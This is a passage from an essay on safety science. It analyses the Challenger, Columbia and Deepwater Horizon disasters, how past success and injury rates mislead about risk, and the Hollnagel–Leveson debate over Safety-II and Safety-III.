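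Few of the people who could have challenged the decision heard the argument. Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the two most senior officials in the launch chain, did not learn of Thiokol's objections. The Commission also noted that no one thought to invite a safety representative to the conference.

### What 24 successful flights could prove

Mulloy's appeal to 24 successful flights can be put in statistical terms. Suppose that every flight has the same chance, *p*, of ending in the loss of the Shuttle, and that the flights are independent, so that the outcome of one tells us nothing about the outcome of another. The chance of *n* flights without a loss is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound on *p*, we look for the value at which a clean record would have been only 5% likely:

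(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 24 flights it gives an upper bound of 3/24, or 12.5%, and solving the equation exactly gives 11.7%. The record that Mulloy cited therefore could not rule out a loss rate of one in every nine flights.

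The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

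The chance of 24 flights without a loss was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, on the engineers' estimate and 0.99999²⁴, or about 99.98%, on the managers'. The clean record was only 1.27 times as likely on the managers' estimate as on the engineers'. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally plausible should have moved only from 50% to about 56% confidence in the managers' figure. Raising the ratio to 20 to 1 would have taken about 300 flights without a loss. By the rule of three, lowering the 95% upper bound on the chance of loss per flight to 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000.

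The one loss was far more informative than the 24 successes. A loss on any given flight was a thousand times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under management's, so the full record of 24 successes and one loss favoured the engineers' estimate by nearly 800 to 1.

Evidence from other rockets was available before the accident. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs. He thought great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably unachievable. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

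Both calculations assume that the 24 flights were repeated trials of the same system, but NASA changed the leak test, the putty supplier and the weight of the casings between flights. The weather also varied. Challenger's joint was at about 31°F, 22 degrees below the previous minimum, so the record contained no trials for launches that cold and was compatible with any failure rate at that temperature. Relaxing a safety limit after each success weakens the evidence further, because the next flight is then riskier than the ones cited as proof of its safety.

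Flights that returned with intact seals were non-events, but they were worth recording, along with the conditions in which they occurred. The managers discussing temperature that night left them out and compared only the flights that had come back with damaged rings. Those flights had taken place at anything from 53°F to 75°F, so temperature seemed not to matter. Once the Commission added the flights without damage, the pattern was clear. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the field joints, compared with only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is less than half of one percent. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since the dividing line was drawn after the accident, but anyone could have plotted the same points beforehand.

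Feynman was especially scornful of the claim that the rings had a "safety factor of three". Officials reasoned that gas had burned only a third as far into a ring as a test had shown it could before the ring failed. He compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge still stands, but it has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack. Likewise, erosion was a sign that the engineers did not understand the joint, and they had no good reason to expect the next burn to stop at the same depth. They predicted erosion using a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points at twice the predicted value and others at half.

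This account can be criticised for relying on hindsight, because the Shuttle had thousands of parts and NASA must have tolerated many oddities that never hurt anyone. One NASA official told the Commission that before the accident people in the programme had regarded the boosters as among their least worrying components. Feynman partly answered this objection by finding the same drift in the main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. The Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA had come to count only a blade that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman's contrast between engineers and managers fit the engines less well, because engineers at the manufacturer put the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 10,000, while those at Marshall put it at 1 in 300.

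### Columbia and the foam

NASA redesigned the booster joint and resumed flying in September 1988. The Shuttle then completed 87 missions without a loss. A vehicle with a 1 in 100 chance of loss on each flight would do that about 42% of the time. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up during re-entry, sixteen minutes before it was due to land, and another crew of seven died.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the physical cause of Columbia's loss was a piece of insulating foam that came off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and struck the left wing. The foam made a hole that let in superheated air during re-entry, and the air melted the wing's aluminium structure from the inside.

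Foam had been hitting Shuttles since the program began. The Board found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images, and Shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents in their heat-resistant tiles. Engineers at first considered the strikes a serious threat. As Shuttles kept landing safely, they and their managers increasingly treated the dents as a maintenance job to finish before the next launch. They called the strikes "in-family", meaning they had seen the problem before and believed they understood it.

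Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near one of the struts that connected the Shuttle to the tank. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a piece about a foot long broke off this ramp and gouged a booster. NASA's photographic specialists recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required someone to resolve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers had classified every earlier bipod loss they knew of this way, but this time they refused. Instead, they asked the tank's project office to find the cause, and let the deadline slip until after Columbia was due back.

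At the review before the next flight, the head of that office argued that foam had not caused dangerous damage to a Shuttle in 112 flights. He also falsely presented the ramp's design as unchanged. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area. The Board called this estimate a sleight of hand. The safety office had started counting after an earlier run of losses, ignored the flights that had no usable pictures, and included the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to shed foam. For the left ramp alone, the Board counted seven losses in 72 flights with adequate images, a rate of about 10%.

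The figure of 112 flights is also misleading because managers needed to know how likely a Shuttle was to survive when a large piece of foam came off the ramp, and most of those flights had no known loss of that kind. The Board eventually identified six such losses on flights before Columbia's last, two of which NASA had missed at the time. Six harmless outcomes in six trials leave a 95% upper bound of 39% on the chance of disaster. (The rule of three would give 50%, but the approximation is poor for so few trials.) The six were also not close repeats of one another, since the pieces ranged from a 1-by-3-inch fragment to one more than two feet long and did not all hit the same place.

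Columbia was lost on the 113th Shuttle flight. NASA flew 22 more before it retired the fleet in 2011, with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million. The risk surely changed over thirty years of repairs and redesigns, so 1 in 68 is only an average, but it is close to what the engineers told Feynman.

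### What the Columbia Board made of past success

Among the organizational causes of the accident, the Board listed "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices". It compared its findings with Vaughan's account of Challenger and found few differences. After 1986, NASA replaced the joint, appointed new managers and set up a headquarters safety office, but people still judged unexplained damage to be safe if the last crew had survived it.

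The Board consulted specialists in high reliability theory and normal accident theory. It decided that neither theory was entirely appropriate for understanding the accident, but it used well-known traits from both to assess NASA. It also examined three organizations that it believed managed high risks successfully. One trait it looked for was the ability to shift between central and local control, which the Berkeley researchers had described on aircraft carriers. NASA fell short on this trait during Columbia's flight, when the team of engineers analysing the foam strike had little direct connection to the managers running the mission. The Board considered this the main reason that communication about the strike was so poor.

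The Board's summary of high reliability theory is questionable. It said the theory holds that a system will be safe if each of its components is highly reliable. On the carriers, though, inexperienced sailors made mistakes and other people caught them, which is a different way to achieve safety. The Board's comparison also has the weakness of the original carrier research in reverse, because the Board looked for bad habits after a disaster.

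In 1999, after several close calls, a team appointed by NASA reviewed how the agency maintained the Shuttle. It warned that the programme was using previous success to justify accepting more risk. The Shuttle had not lost a crew in more than a decade, and Columbia was not lost until 2003, so the warning did not depend on knowing the outcome.

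## Deepwater Horizon: a good injury record and a blowout

NASA's managers misjudged the evidence from past flights, but that evidence did concern the parts that later failed. The drilling contractor Transocean measured safety mainly by how often its workers were hurt or could have been, which has little to do with whether a well will blow out. On 20 April 2010, its rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing work on BP's Macondo well, off Louisiana, when oil and gas surged up to the rig and exploded, killing eleven men.

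BP and Transocean executives were visiting that day. By a widely repeated account, they had come partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury (one that keeps somebody off work). The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling mentions a rig tour but no commendation in its chapter on the well's last pressure test. The tour reached the drill shack, where the crew ran the well, during that test. Daun Winslow, a Transocean executive, could tell that the drilling team was confused about something and asked two senior Transocean men to stay and help.

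### What the test checks

The Deepwater Horizon's last job was to seal the well temporarily, until another rig came to bring it into production. During drilling, a column of heavy mud holds back the oil and gas. BP planned to replace much of the mud with seawater, which is lighter, and to rely on cement at the bottom of the well. The only backup was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, and someone had to notice a leak in time to close the valves.

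A negative pressure test recreates those conditions while the crew can still reverse them:

1. The crew pumps seawater down the drill pipe to push the mud out of the upper part of the well, in this case to 8,367 feet below sea level.
2. They close a rubber ring, the annular preventer, around the pipe at the seabed. The mud above it, in the riser that connects the well to the rig, then no longer presses on the well.
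3. They open a valve at the top of the drill pipe and let fluid out until the pressure falls to zero.
4. They close the valve and watch the gauge.

If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero. If the pressure rises, or fluid keeps flowing while the valve is open, something is leaking into the well. The crew had already completed two other pressure tests successfully that day, but neither could check the cement at the bottom.

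### The readings and the "bladder effect"

The National Commission's investigators reconstructed the test from recorded pressures and witness accounts. Pressures are in pounds per square inch (psi). The kill line is a separate narrow pipe that runs from the rig to the blowout preventer.

| Time | What the crew did | What they should have seen | What they saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:53 pm | Closed the annular preventer | About 1,600 psi in the drill pipe | 2,325 psi |
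| 4:55 pm | Opened the kill line to the well | Equal pressures in both pipes | 1,400 psi in the drill pipe, 645 in the kill line |
| 4:58 pm | Let fluid out of the drill pipe, then closed it | Zero, and no rise | A fall to only 260 psi, then a rise to 1,262 |
| 5:26 pm | Did the same again | Three to five barrels of fluid, then zero | About 15 barrels, then a rise to 773 psi |
| 5:53 pm | Let fluid out through the kill line | Zero, and no rise | A fall to about zero, then a rise to 1,400 psi |
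| From about 7:15 pm | Watched the kill line for 30 minutes | Zero in both pipes | Zero in the kill line, 1,400 psi in the drill pipe |

At 5:10 the crew noticed fluid dropping in the riser because the annular preventer was leaking, which was a possible harmless explanation for the early readings. Jimmy Harrell, one of the men Winslow had asked to stay, told them to tighten the preventer. After that, the leak could no longer explain the pressure, which rose twice more. Later analysis showed that 1,400 psi was roughly what the reservoir would have produced with no cement at all.

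According to three BP witnesses, Jason Anderson, a Transocean supervisor, attributed the 1,400 psi to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud in the riser pushed on the rubber ring and passed its pressure into the well. They recalled him saying, "this happens all the time". Transocean disputes their accounts, and the Transocean men most closely involved died in the explosion, so investigators could not interview them. Every industry expert the investigators consulted said no such effect exists. Even if it did, letting the fluid out would have released the pressure.

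Don Vidrine, one of BP's two supervisors on the rig, kept talking about the 1,400 psi reading on the drill pipe for so long that the crew found it funny. He had them repeat the test on the kill line. The kill line read zero, and the group accepted that result even though the drill pipe still read 1,400. Both pipes opened into the same well, so the different readings meant that something was wrong with the test or the well.

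The kill line may have been clogged by spacer, a fluid that crews pump between mud and seawater to keep them apart. BP had made this spacer from leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock. Using the material as a spacer let BP dump it overboard instead of shipping it ashore as hazardous waste. BP used 454 barrels, more than twice the usual amount, and some leaked below the blowout preventer. The crew could have pumped it clear and started again.

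Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test, and federal regulators did not require one. Nobody on the rig had worked out what pressures or volumes to expect, or agreed on what would count as a failure. The National Commission's investigators concluded that the men assumed the cement was good and kept running tests and explaining the results until they had convinced themselves it was. A week after the blowout, Vidrine's colleague Bob Kaluza still described the results as "rock solid".

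Repeating a test until it passes makes the pass weaker evidence. Suppose a leaking well has a 10% chance of looking sound in any one test, and that the tests are independent. A crew that stops at the first pass would approve that well within four attempts about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). On the carriers, a single mismatch between arresting-gear settings was enough to stop a landing. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) used the mismatch between drill pipe and kill line as a case study in non-technical skills. *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), from a separate inquiry by the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, found that work went ahead although several tests had failed to show that the cement was sound.

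### Why injury rates do not measure blowout risk

*Personal safety* is the prevention of injuries to individual workers, such as crushed fingers and injuries from falls or dropped tools. *Process safety* is the prevention of fires, explosions and releases of hazardous substances. Guardrails, gloves and careful lifting reduce injuries but don't keep gas out of a well. That depends on sound cement, enough mud, a working blowout preventer and people who recognize a leak.

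One decision at Macondo reduced the crew's risk of injury but made a blowout more likely. BP wanted to lock the top of the well's steel lining in place, which required hanging 100,000 pounds of pipe below the locking device. Heavy pipes called drill collars could have supplied the weight over a short length, and BP had some on the rig. But the crew would have had to assemble them piece by piece, which would have taken time and added to the risk of injury. BP instead chose lighter pipe that was ready to use. It needed 3,000 feet of this pipe, so it planned to set the upper cement plug unusually deep. Because BP also wanted to set the plug in seawater, the crew had to remove about 3,300 feet of mud from the well, which put more strain on the cement at the bottom.

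Injury rates also barely change when the risk of a blowout changes. Transocean's fleet had roughly 150 recordable injuries in 2010, going by its published rate and hours worked. If such a fleet had a 2% chance each year of a blowout that kills nine employees, and bad decisions doubled that chance to 4%, the expected number of recordable cases would rise by 0.18 a year (an extra 2% of nine). Nobody could detect that increase in a total of 150, which would often vary by a dozen through chance alone.

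A company that is careless about ladders may well be careless about cementing its wells, so a bad injury record is a reason to worry. A good record is much weaker evidence of safety, because a company can reduce injuries without making its wells any safer.

### The warning from Texas City

BP had been told this three years earlier by a panel formed after an accident at its Texas City refinery. The accident, on 23 March 2005, killed 15 people and injured more than 170, according to a Department of Energy safety advisory (2007). The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to set up an independent inquiry. The resulting BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) became known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. Its 11 members included Nancy Leveson, the engineer who objects to equating reliability with safety.

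The panel found that BP had emphasized personal safety and greatly reduced its injury rates, but had not emphasized process safety. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the panel said BP had "mistakenly interpreted" the falling injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe too.

The injury rates left out problems that were easy to find. Consultants working for the panel reported that the refineries had ignored dangerously thin pipes and had left equipment tests overdue or done them badly, according to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*. All five of BP's US refineries had failed to learn from near misses.

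Investigators chose Texas City and Macondo because disasters had happened there, so the two cases can't show that good injury figures make disasters more likely. The panel examined refineries rather than drilling rigs, but its finding applied directly to a company that would soon judge a year of offshore work by its injury rate.

### Transocean's "best year"

In its 2011 proxy statement, Transocean acknowledged the "tragic loss of life" in the Gulf and then called 2010 "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". A letter from Transocean (2011) that August shows that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had quoted this wording and asked the company for its basis. The safety statistics included nine of the 11 men killed, who were Transocean employees, but the formulas gave their deaths very little weight. Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*,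 overstated this by writing that the statistics had "ignored" the 11 deaths.

The company relied on two measures. Its *total recordable incident rate* was the number of injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked. A death counted as one case, the same as a cut that needed stitches. Its *total potential severity rate* scored each incident by how badly it could have hurt someone, from 1 point for minor first aid to 30 for a death. In a second letter to the SEC, from November, Transocean (2011) set out three years of figures:

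| Year | Recordable incident rate | Potential severity rate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 34.0 (43.5 by the later method) | 2 |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 4 |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 9 |

More people died in 2010 than in either of the other two years. The incident rate fell from 0.77 to 0.74, or about six fewer cases over the hours worked in 2010, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The severity figure was better in 2010 than in 2008 only after the company recalculated the 2008 figure. It had a fair reason to recalculate, since it had stopped giving credit for mitigating factors from 2009. But the company had only begun tracking severity in 2007, so its "history" on that measure covered four years.

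At 30 points each, the nine deaths would have contributed 270 points to a fleet total of 7,133, or less than 4%. SEC staff asked how the Deepwater Horizon's score compared with the other rigs' scores. The revised disclosure gave a range from zero to 677.7 but did not name the rig with the highest score.

Safety determined a quarter of the executives' target bonus. Under the plan's formula, the safety portion for 2010 would have been 115% of its target. Because of the deaths, and on the chief executive's recommendation, the board's compensation committee paid nothing for the incident rate but kept the payment for severity, which reduced the safety portion to 67.4% of target. The whole bonus came to 44.8% of target. Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011) put the chief executive's bonus at $374,062, of which roughly $140,000 was for safety,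 based on the plan's weights. The committee had been stricter in earlier years, paying nothing for safety in 2008, when two people died, and cancelling the executives' bonuses altogether in 2009, when four people died.

### Leading indicators

Injury rates and death tolls are *lagging indicators*, which count harm that has already happened. *Leading indicators* count conditions that may come before harm, such as overdue maintenance, safety tests passed or failed, alarms, and small leaks. After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP's senior executives to use new indicators and improve incident reporting. Leaks and overdue tests are much more common than explosions, so managers get data every month and can fix what they find.

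Several things could have been counted at Macondo. BP changed its procedure for sealing the well at least four times in the nine days before the blowout, and the National Commission's investigators found no evidence of a formal risk assessment for any of the changes. Transocean had recently had a similar near miss on another job but had not taught its lessons to the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

People can improve a leading indicator without improving safety. A manager can clear overdue maintenance by extending the deadlines, or silence alarms by raising the level at which they sound. NASA recorded its O-ring problem as closed while engineers were still trying to solve it. An indicator can also mislead when everyone is honest. A tally of safety tests on 20 April would have listed the negative pressure test as a pass, because the men who ran it believed it had passed.

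Transocean's severity rate had some merits of a leading indicator, because a heavy object dropped from a height scored points even if it hit nobody. But the managers responsible for a rig assigned the scores, subject to company review, and executives' bonuses depended on the total. The scale also stopped at one death, so an event that could kill a whole crew scored no higher.

Companies also seldom know whether their indicators predict disasters, because there are too few disasters to check them against. Suppose that half of all rigs have a lot of overdue maintenance and that this doubles their chance of a blowout. A researcher would need data on about 70 blowouts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each rig averaged one blowout per thousand years of operation, a fleet of 130 rigs would take more than five centuries to have 70 blowouts.

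A company could instead check its indicators against *kicks*, which are unwanted flows of oil, gas or water into a well. Every blowout starts as a kick, but crews stop most kicks before they get out of control. An indicator that predicted kicks might still not measure what turns a few of them into blowouts. At Macondo, the men watching the well missed several signs of a kick during the last hour.

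## The Safety-II proposal to study what goes right

A drilling company that relies on blowouts to test its safety indicators may wait centuries for a result. Erik Hollnagel proposed that safety specialists study the days when work goes well, which are far more common. His 2014 book *Safety-I and Safety-II* sets out this idea and two definitions of safety. Under *Safety-I*, an organization is safe when as few things as possible go wrong, while under *Safety-II* it is safe when as many things as possible go right.

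The proposal came out of *resilience engineering*, a research field that studies how systems cope with varying and unexpected conditions. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, credits Hollnagel, David Woods, Sidney Dekker and others with developing it. Cooper (2020), in a critique titled *The Emperor has no clothes*, treats Safety-II, "Safety Differently" and "Human and Organizational Performance" as one movement.

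### From one failure to 9,999 successes

In *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) made the case to hospitals for studying what goes right. They built on EUROCONTROL's 2013 white paper of the same title, which was about air traffic management.

The argument for Safety-II starts from the fact that successes far outnumber failures. An activity that fails once in 10,000 times succeeds the other 9,999 times. Regulators require detailed reports on the failure, and specialists look for its causes, enter it in databases and discuss it at conferences. Almost nobody examines the successes. Hospitals fail more often, harming somewhere between a few percent and 10% of their inpatients, but even there most care goes well.

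Hollnagel and colleagues argue that successes and failures at work come from the same source. In their view, a machine part either works or doesn't, but people constantly adjust what they do to fit the circumstances, and these adjustments nearly always lead to good outcomes and occasionally to bad ones. The shared drug package in the Nottingham case was an adjustment that ended badly. If failures came instead from broken parts and careless people, and successes simply from the absence of both, a researcher would learn little by watching work go well, however often it did.

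If everyday adjustments usually keep the work going, a manager who eliminates them to prevent a rare failure will also prevent many successes. Proponents of Safety-II therefore want managers to treat people as a resource instead of a hazard.

Under Safety-I, perfect safety leaves managers with "nothing to measure", as EUROCONTROL put it, so they cannot show that their efforts worked. Hollnagel and colleagues would instead measure safety by the presence of acceptable outcomes. They argue that spending on safety then pays off even in a year when no accident would have happened, because it improves ordinary work.

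That is true of some spending, such as on an extra nurse for a crowded ward, who helps every day. But a blowout preventer contributes nothing to an ordinary day's drilling and is useful only in an emergency that may never happen. A company that judged its safety spending by the effect on ordinary work would have little reason to buy one.

Hollnagel and colleagues also advise choosing events to learn from by their frequency rather than their severity, because small, frequent events are easier to understand and change. Transocean's injury rate illustrates the risk of this approach, since injuries were frequent but had little to do with blowouts. Hollnagel and colleagues also say people must stay alert to the possibility of failure, and an organization that followed only the first piece of advice could end up like Transocean.

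### What the procedure says and what people do

Hollnagel calls the variation in how people do a job *performance variability*. Instructions cannot cover every situation, and time, staff and information run short, so people improvise. Their adjustments are approximate for the same reasons, but usually good enough. In a set of slides, Hollnagel (2017) compares this to walking through a crowd, where people avoid bumping into one another because each keeps adjusting to what the others are doing or about to do.

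*The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital emergency department. Its written instructions assume it has enough capacity for the patients who arrive. When it doesn't, doctors order tests early, switch between patients while they wait for results, decide who can wait longest and move people into an assessment unit to free space.

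Hollnagel calls work as the instructions describe it *work-as-imagined* and work as it happens on the ward *work-as-done*. The people who write procedures mostly see work-as-imagined. A gap between the two is unavoidable if there are too many procedures to follow. In Hollnagel's slides, an emergency operation on a broken hip involves about 75 guidelines and policies, and Hollnagel and colleagues mention publicly funded health systems with more than 2,000 policies technically in force.

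Some work-as-done makes patients safer without appearing in any procedure. Verhagen and colleagues describe an experienced secretary who kept her own checklist for patients on blood thinners who were due for surgery, although this was not formally her job. When a treatment plan differed from the usual practice, she phoned the physicians to ask whether they had meant it. A hospital that replaced her with a scheduling system built from her job description would lose this safeguard, probably without knowing it had existed.

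Variability can also cause harm without anyone making an obvious mistake. Hollnagel and colleagues imagine a day when a nurse has a headache, the staff are celebrating the wedding of a doctor's daughter, and two neighbouring departments are arguing over resources. Each is unremarkable, but together they might lead to an error that none would have caused alone. Hollnagel calls this *functional resonance*. His Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, has analysts list the functions in a piece of work, describe how each can vary, and trace how the variations could reinforce one another.

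An explanation of this kind is easy to produce after an accident, since any day contains some combination of ordinary circumstances. To find out whether a combination matters, an investigator would need to know how often it occurred on days when nobody was harmed. This is one of the better arguments for studying successes, and it applies to Hollnagel's own explanations too.

### Event or non-event?

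In his 2014 book Hollnagel called Weick's definition clever, but doubted that anyone could count or even notice a non-event. His solution, which Haavik and colleagues quote, was to "turn the tables" and call safety a *dynamic event*, where the event is an activity going well and the non-event is a failure. In his 2017 slides he wrote both views as sums, Weick's of the accidents that did not happen and his own of the acceptable outcomes.

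Accident-free outcomes are no easier to count when they are called events rather than non-events. If a hospital performs 10,000 operations and one ends in an accident, subtraction gives 9,999 without an accident under either name.

The sum can also be misleading. Suppose one hospital performs 10,000 operations with one accidental death and another performs 20,000 with ten. The first has 9,999 successes and the second has 19,990, so the second is about twice as safe by Hollnagel's formula, although its patients are five times as likely to die accidentally. Elsewhere in the slides, he refers to how frequently people succeed, which suggests he also had a rate in mind. A success rate avoids this problem, but it is just 100% minus the failure rate.

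"Acceptable outcome" does add something if it means more than the absence of an accident. A cancelled operation is not an accident, but it leaves the patient untreated. On this reading, Hollnagel is measuring whether the hospital does its job, and safety is only part of that job. The hospital could then improve its score by cancelling fewer operations, even if it harmed a few more patients.

Kathleen Sutcliffe and Weick replied in 2013, before the book but after Hollnagel had begun to promote Safety-II. They acknowledged that preoccupation with failure, the first of their five principles, "may seem antithetical to the spirit of Safety-II", but said the two are compatible if safety is a dynamic non-event. Their answer makes sense on an aircraft carrier, where an observer who studied only successful landings would find a dozen people listening for mistakes, so looking for failure is part of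 how the crew succeeds.

Haavik and colleagues conclude that Hollnagel's change of definition was little more than wordplay, but that the new wording reflects a different way of looking at work. Researchers on high-reliability organizations study what sets unusually safe organizations apart. Resilience engineers study all kinds of workplaces, because they expect to find the same sort of adjustments behind good and bad results. The two groups also tend to give different advice about variability. Operators in many high-reliability organizations avoid unfamiliar conditions and stick closely to procedures, whereas proponents of resilience engineering have urged organizations to vary their responses more, to match the variety of problems they face. A nuclear plant and an emergency department might be right to follow different advice.

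I think the disagreement about variability is substantive, while the dispute over the word "event" is only about wording. Either wording still requires deciding what counts as going right, and Haavik and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this without some idea of what could go wrong. They cite a comparison by their co-author Andrew Hale, who found that Dutch railways had an exemplary record of protecting passengers and a dire one of protecting track maintenance workers. Counting safe train journeys would have missed the danger to those workers.

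### Leveson's objections

Nancy Leveson edited a 2006 book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods, but she has since become one of the sharpest critics of Safety-II. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) objected that what Hollnagel calls Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. She developed the criticism in a later paper on healthcare, *Safety-III*.

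Hollnagel describes Safety-I as reactive, and Leveson replies that no industry works that way. Hospitals sterilize instruments before anyone gets an infection. Aircraft designers use connectors that fit together in only one way, so that a mechanic cannot join the wrong wires. Engineers also do not generally regard people as a liability. They keep people in automated systems because people can deal with events the designers did not foresee. Leveson says the US Federal Aviation Administration is resisting single-pilot cockpits for safety reasons.

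She is right about engineering practice, though she makes Hollnagel's account sound cruder than it is. Hollnagel and colleagues include risk assessment and hazard removal in Safety-I, so "reactive" is a poor label for it, but they don't describe people who simply wait for accidents. Safety-I does exist as a way of measuring safety performance, as Transocean's safety bonuses showed.

Leveson also objects that Hollnagel never defines "goes right". Patients may enjoy their hospital meals, or dislike them because the kitchen has cut the salt for people with heart disease. If a hospital raises its profits by employing fewer nurses, an accountant would count that as going right, but it probably makes patients less safe. Hollnagel wrote that it is more important for things to go right than for things not to go wrong. That statement is appalling if "right" means that a chemical plant meets its daily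 quota and "wrong" means that it releases toxic chemicals. If "right" means only that no accident happens, the statement is empty, because its two halves mean the same thing.

The plant also shows why more successes need not mean fewer losses. If it makes more chemicals, it may meet its quota more often and also pollute more. Hollnagel could answer that a day with a toxic release is not an acceptable outcome, however much the plant produced. This is a fair reading, since the white paper refers to "intended and acceptable outcomes". But then somebody has to list the unacceptable outcomes before counting the successes, and Leveson thinks safety work should start with making that list.

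Leveson also separates reliability from safety more sharply than most writers on high-reliability organizations. A gun that fires every time someone pulls the trigger is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but firing it is safe only in the desert. A procedure can likewise become unsafe when circumstances change. Leveson describes a nurse who did not give patients a certain drug before surgery. This had never caused any trouble until the hospital introduced a new type of operation that required the drug. Nobody told the nurse, the doctor was confused about who was responsible, and everyone assumed that someone else had given it. The omission happened three times before investigators applied Leveson's methods to it.

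This objection is stronger against some of its targets than others. Weick and his co-authors had argued that unvarying performance cannot cope with the unexpected, and Hollnagel defines Safety-II as the ability to succeed under *varying* conditions. Neither recommended that the nurse carry on as before. Leveson also claims that organizations that follow high-reliability principles "religiously" have had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, and cites the inquiries into Texas City and Deepwater Horizon. Those are odd examples, because the panel she served on found that BP's refineries had failed to learn from near misses, which is the opposite of being preoccupied with failure.

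Leveson's most serious objection is that success breeds overconfidence. When a long time passes without a loss, people believe the risk has fallen and may start to behave in ways that increase it. Hospitals used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before it gave a patient a massive overdose because of a design flaw and a gradual change in how operators used it. Leveson also draws on the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's point that people looking for efficiency drift toward the limits of safe behaviour. They usually cannot tell where a limit is until they cross it and something goes wrong. If nothing goes wrong, they conclude that crossing it is fine.

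NASA's managers reasoned this way about foam and O-rings. But Leveson's objection leaves out that, in the case of the O-rings, the best warning of the Challenger disaster came from successful flights. The managers mistakenly counted those flights as proof of safety instead of studying all of them closely.

Leveson writes that she cannot imagine why accident investigators would spend time on how things usually go right, since they already know this. When a driver fails to brake, everyone knows how drivers normally stop. But to explain why the nurse did not give the drug, investigators had to find out that she did not normally give it, that the drug did not come up in the usual conversation between doctor and nurse, and that the electronic record did not specify who should give it. These are facts about ordinary work at the hospital, and it is hard to see how anyone could have explained the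 omission without them.

### Safety-III

Leveson calls her alternative *Safety-III*, though she says she uses the name only for convenience. *Safety III; more of a prequel than a sequel*, from patientsikkerhed.dk, points out that she draws on methods from the Second World War, even though the name sounds like a successor to Hollnagel's proposal.

She defines safety as freedom from losses that the people with a stake in the system consider unacceptable. Engineers first identify those losses, then the hazards that could lead to them, and then how each hazard could arise. They try to eliminate each hazard, and if they can't, to make it rarer or limit the damage. In one of her examples, hospital staff sometimes connect a tube for liquid food to one meant for medication or oxygen. Designing the tubes so that they don't fit one another will prevent these mistakes, whereas a policy telling staff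 to be careful will only reduce them.

Much of this is standard engineering. Safety-III adds an emphasis on the system as a whole, because a hospital can fail even when each person and device performs as intended. For instance, the laboratory may analyse a blood sample correctly, but the result may not reach the doctor.

The tubes are also a good counterexample to one of Hollnagel and colleagues' stronger statements, that "safety cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work". Tubes that do not fit one another constrain what a nurse can do, which makes patients safer. Leveson admits that constraints can backfire. Airlines lock cockpit doors to keep attackers out, but a Germanwings co-pilot used the lock to keep his captain out while flying the aircraft into a mountain. She still favours locked doors, because the danger they guard against is more common.

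She agrees with Hollnagel that people have to adapt, but insists that they can only if the system lets them. They need a way to notice a hazard, accurate information in time to act on it, and a way to intervene. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement, and the operators lost the instruments that would have shown what was happening in the reactors. They were highly trained, and better training in adaptation would not have restored the power.

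### How far the two sides can agree

Hollnagel and colleagues had already given up some of the positions that Leveson attacked. In 2015 they wrote that Safety-I and Safety-II are complementary and that organizations should combine them. They also accepted that most harmful events are simple enough for the older methods, or at least can be treated that way without serious harm. These statements fit poorly with their remark that any solution based on Safety-I thinking "can make things worse".

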